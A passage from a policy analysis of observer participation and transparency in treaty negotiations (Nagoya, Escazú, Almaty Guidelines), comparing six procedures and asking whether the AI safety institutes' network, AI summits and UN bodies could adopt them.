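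The parties reached agreement partly by deleting disputed passages or making them vague. They also feared a repeat of Copenhagen, and most regions stood to lose something if the protocol failed because it was part of a package with a new strategic plan and a decision on funding. Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that delegates would not have reached a deal in Nagoya without the private meeting. The wider consultations that followed also contributed, since the private meeting's text was not enough. The case shows that governments can draft a treaty with observers at the table, but it does not show that they can make their last concessions under those conditions.

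The effect of the seats is less clear. Suiseeya (2014), in *Negotiating the Nagoya Protocol*, found that indigenous peoples' arguments about justice had limited reach in the talks, although the forum was supposedly inclusive. Yet the final text refers to indigenous and local communities in 13 of its 36 articles. Coolsaet and Pitseys, in *Fair and Equitable Negotiations?*, attribute the protocol's stronger protection of traditional knowledge mainly to the African countries, which had pressed for it throughout. Observers seem to have done best where a group of states wanted the same thing.

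These African delegations were also understaffed. Half the African countries at the working group's meetings sent a single delegate, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa averaged 8.9 delegates each.

In 2014, the parties gave indigenous communities two permanent observer seats on the committee that oversees compliance, and the communities pick their own candidates. *Inclusion in Global Environmental Governance* attributes the seats to years of work in the smaller drafting meetings, which one indigenous representative called "the closest to the decision". Ecuador and Mexico supported the communities, while Canada was largely opposed.

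### The Escazú Agreement

The Escazú Agreement covers public access to environmental information, decisions and courts in Latin America and the Caribbean, and protects people who defend the environment. Ten countries started the process at a UN conference in 2012. A negotiating committee held nine meetings between 2014 and 2018, and governments adopted the treaty in Escazú, Costa Rica, in March 2018.

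Members of the public elected representatives to take part in the talks. Muñoz Ávila, Barragán and colleagues explain in *Regional Agreement on Access to Information, Public Participation and Justice* that the treaty's definition of "the public" covers individuals, communities, universities and companies as well as NGOs and, unlike the climate talks, does not divide them into sectors. The definition excludes people from outside the region, which keeps Western organisations from filling the observer seats.

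The UN's economic commission for the region, ECLAC, ran the talks. Its report on the sixth meeting, held in Brasília in March 2017, lists elected representatives and other members of the public among those attending, and ECLAC webcast the meeting live. ECLAC also posted a compiled draft on its website, with a note of which articles each round had settled, so an expert could see which articles were still open and how fast the committee was moving. The representatives could speak but not vote, and governments decided on the text.

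Governments settled how the public would take part before they reached the hardest articles. ECLAC (2020) lists a plan of action in 2013, a decision in 2014, a work plan in 2015 and detailed rules on participation in 2016. In 2018 governments extended the arrangement until the treaty's conference could adopt permanent rules.

At the Escazú Agreement's first conference, in April 2022, Bolivia proposed removing the public's representative from the presiding officers, the small group that steers the treaty's work between conferences. The other parties rejected this, according to Mongabay's *Citizen participation a key achievement at the first COP* (2022). Bolivia could have held up the rules of procedure, which require consensus, but the conference adopted them with the representative included. One elected representative now sits with the presiding officers and can speak but not vote. Representatives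 also have two seats at the main table during conferences, according to ECLAC's *Who are the representatives of the public of the Escazú Agreement?* Anyone from the region may suggest wording, but governments consider it only if at least one party submits it.

The talks probably concluded for reasons that would not apply everywhere. A government that disliked public participation had little reason to join negotiations on a treaty about it, and governments that did join would have looked foolish shutting the public out. No deadline forced the committee to finish in one night. Countries could also decline to join the treaty, and only 12 of the 33 eligible countries had ratified it by April 2022. A more private negotiation might have produced a text that more of them could accept, though nobody can test this.

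Elections also have limits. In November 2022, everyone registered with the treaty's public mechanism could vote for the six current representatives, according to ECLAC's *Meet the new elected representatives of the public for the Escazú Agreement* (2022). One elected representative wrote in Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled* that the role is voluntary and "remains little known and poorly understood". When few people know about the role, a well-organised group may find it easy to elect its candidate.

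### The Almaty Guidelines

The Aarhus Convention is an older treaty on the same subject, mostly among European and Central Asian countries. Article 3(7) legally requires each party to promote the convention's principles in other international forums that deal with the environment. In 2005 the parties met in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and adopted the Almaty Guidelines, which are non-binding recommendations on how to do so. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published them in *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention* (2005).

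Under the Guidelines, the public should be able to take part at all relevant stages, including in smaller groups, unless there is a reasonable basis for excluding them. The standards for exclusion should be clear and, if possible, available in advance. Organisers may limit numbers when this is unavoidable for practical reasons. People should also get the documents produced for a meeting and a chance to influence the decision while options are still open.

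Campaigners have complained that European states did not act on these commitments in the climate talks. Friends of the Earth, for example, complained about the EU's silence in Bonn in 2015. ECO counted 135 countries that wanted observers in the room there. They were Mexico and the members of the G77 and China, and none were in the EU.

The EU could defend its silence on the grounds that speaking up would not have opened the Bonn groups, because Japan's objection alone kept them closed and Japan is not a party to the Aarhus Convention. The Guidelines also exclude meetings attended only by the EU's own members, where the EU works out its position. Parties may apply the Guidelines in phases, with special emphasis on UNECE's own treaties, and only as far as suits each forum's procedures, but these limits don't explain silence, since a delegate can promote a principle just by speaking up for it.

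Outsiders can at least check what governments have done. IEEP, a European policy institute, examined how Belgium consulted people at home before international environmental meetings and what its delegates said at those meetings about participation. A similar study of the larger EU states would better support the complaint.

### Six procedures

The Almaty standard suggests that any forum should keep a meeting open unless a government gives a reason to close it. In the UN cyber talks, governments can keep an organisation out without explaining themselves publicly, so even those with a weak preference for privacy can easily object. Requiring a reason would deter governments that gain less from a closed meeting than they lose by objecting publicly, but it would not stop a determined one. In Bonn, Japan did give a reason, and the groups stayed closed because nobody had the power to judge whether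 it was good enough.

A chair could instead close the meeting and publish a summary the same day, without naming any government. The COP31 presidency did something similar when it published the ideas raised in its private consultations. Observers at the climate talks have asked for a daily bulletin, according to UNFCCC's *Agenda Item 4. Current Modes of Observer Engagement*, which lists suggestions that the parties have not agreed to. A summary would tell experts which questions are in dispute, but not the disputed wording. It also has to be accurate, and developing countries complained that the summaries of the WTO reform talks misreported their positions. If every delegation had to approve the summary first, the chair could not publish it the same day, but a chair can publish a personal account without anyone's approval.

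Publishing each draft helps technical experts more, because they can correct only what they can read. The climate talks, the Escazú committee and the Council of Europe's AI committee all did this for at least part of their work. Publication tends to stop near the end of negotiations, when small changes matter most, as it did in Antalya and in the last months of the AI treaty talks. Chairs can usually publish their own drafts, but publishing a text that belongs to the parties may require the parties' consent.

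Written comments are more useful if the chair has to answer them, and the AI treaty talks had no such requirement. The Almaty Guidelines recommend publishing what the public submits and showing what effect it had, but none of the negotiations described here has done both consistently. The main drawback is the time it takes. If the co-chairs of the UN's AI dialogue had spent ten minutes answering each of their 1,500 submissions, they would have needed 250 hours, or about six working weeks. Grouping similar comments would make this much quicker. Little is known about whether having to answer leads chairs to change a text, but a published reply would at least show whether they had understood the problem a comment raised.

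Governments can also put outside experts on their own delegations. No other state can block this, and the experts can hear the discussion without it being made public. However, they work for the government that brought them, so they can't openly criticise its position. Governments with weak civil services need this help most, but Böhmelt found that they bring outside experts least often. Travel money might change that. Canada, Spain and Switzerland paid for developing-country delegates to attend the Montreal talks, and donors could pay for a technical adviser in the same way, provided the receiving government chooses the adviser.

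The most demanding procedure is to give a fixed number of elected observers seats in the small groups. How much this helps depends on what those observers are allowed to do. One Ocean Hub's *Participation at BBNJ negotiations matters* reports that at one session of the talks on a high seas treaty, pandemic rules limited civil society to two people in the room during the second week. They could not speak until states had finished their closing remarks on the last day, and other registered observers followed the informal talks silently online. Two silent seats are worth much less than the places in Montreal. Delegates who fear publicity could ask elected observers to promise to report the arguments without saying who made them, which is easier to enforce with a few people than with hundreds.

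| Procedure | In the room | Speaking | Draft text | Record | Cost to delegates' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open unless a state gives a reason | Yes, until a state objects | Only if other rules allow it | Usually | Observers' own notes | High while open, none once closed |
| Same-day summary without names | No | No | No | Yes, but only the main arguments | Low |
| Publishing each draft | No | No | Yes | Successive versions of the text | Low, higher if positions are already known |
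| Written comments with replies | No | In writing | Only if the chair also publishes it | Comments and replies | Low |
| Experts on delegations | Yes, for chosen experts | If the delegation lets them | Yes | None for the public | Very low |
| Elected observers | Yes, for a few | Yes, if the seat includes it | Yes | Reports to those who elected them | Moderate, lower with a promise not to name speakers |

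Publishing drafts and replying to comments work best together, and neither requires experts to be in the room. They would suit talks where delegates mainly fear being seen to concede. But they don't let experts hear why a clause is vague, which is the main argument for adding a few elected observers or an adviser on a delegation.

### Who could adopt them

The Network of AI safety institutes could adopt such procedures most easily, because it has no published rules that a member could refuse to change. The UK, as coordinator, could propose posting the draft of the Network's next guidance, which is about AI agents, for comment and publishing the replies. The American institute has already invited comments on its own guidance. The Network publishes its guidance jointly, so a member could still refuse, in which case any institute could publish its own contribution.

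The Network could borrow the Almaty idea of stating the grounds for closure in advance. Its members could list the subjects they will discuss only in private, such as biological weapons tests and ways around a model's safeguards, and open their other discussions. They could also offer two seats to third-party evaluators, who would elect their own representatives. One vote per organisation would be safer than Escazú's one vote per person, because a large testing firm could register all its staff as voters.

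A summit host formally has even more freedom. Switzerland could publish a draft declaration some weeks before the Geneva summit in June 2027, invite comments and issue daily summaries of the final talks. No government could veto these steps, but a host may avoid them for fear that a government would refuse to sign the declaration. That risk looks small for a non-binding text, since the refusals to sign in Paris were about the content. Elected observers would be harder to arrange, since the summits have no permanent register of participants and each host would have to build one.

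In a UN body that works by consensus, a procedure is easier to adopt if the chair already has the power to use it. Climate chairs can publish drafts, issue summaries and ask a government that wants a closed meeting for its reasons, though the government may decline to answer. A binding duty to give reasons, or a guaranteed seat with a right to speak, would need the parties' agreement, and one state could refuse. Russia would very probably block any such rule at the weapons convention and in the cyber talks. Climate parties have already resisted a smaller change. According to the UNFCCC, when observers asked to speak in turn with governments during plenaries, parties objected that the process belongs to them.

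The General Assembly can avoid this problem when it creates a new process, because it can vote on the terms. The co-chairs of the UN's AI dialogue in New York in May 2027 could publish drafts of the "common understandings" and reply to comments without a new vote. Giving outsiders seats in the consultations among governments would probably require another Assembly vote, in which a majority would be enough.

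Consensus can also protect an existing rule. Bolivia made its proposal in 2022, while the Escazú parties were still adopting their permanent rules, and a similar attempt now would have to win over every other party. Delegates lose this protection if they must confirm the rules at each meeting, as they do at the weapons convention, because a state that cannot change the rules can refuse to let the meeting start.
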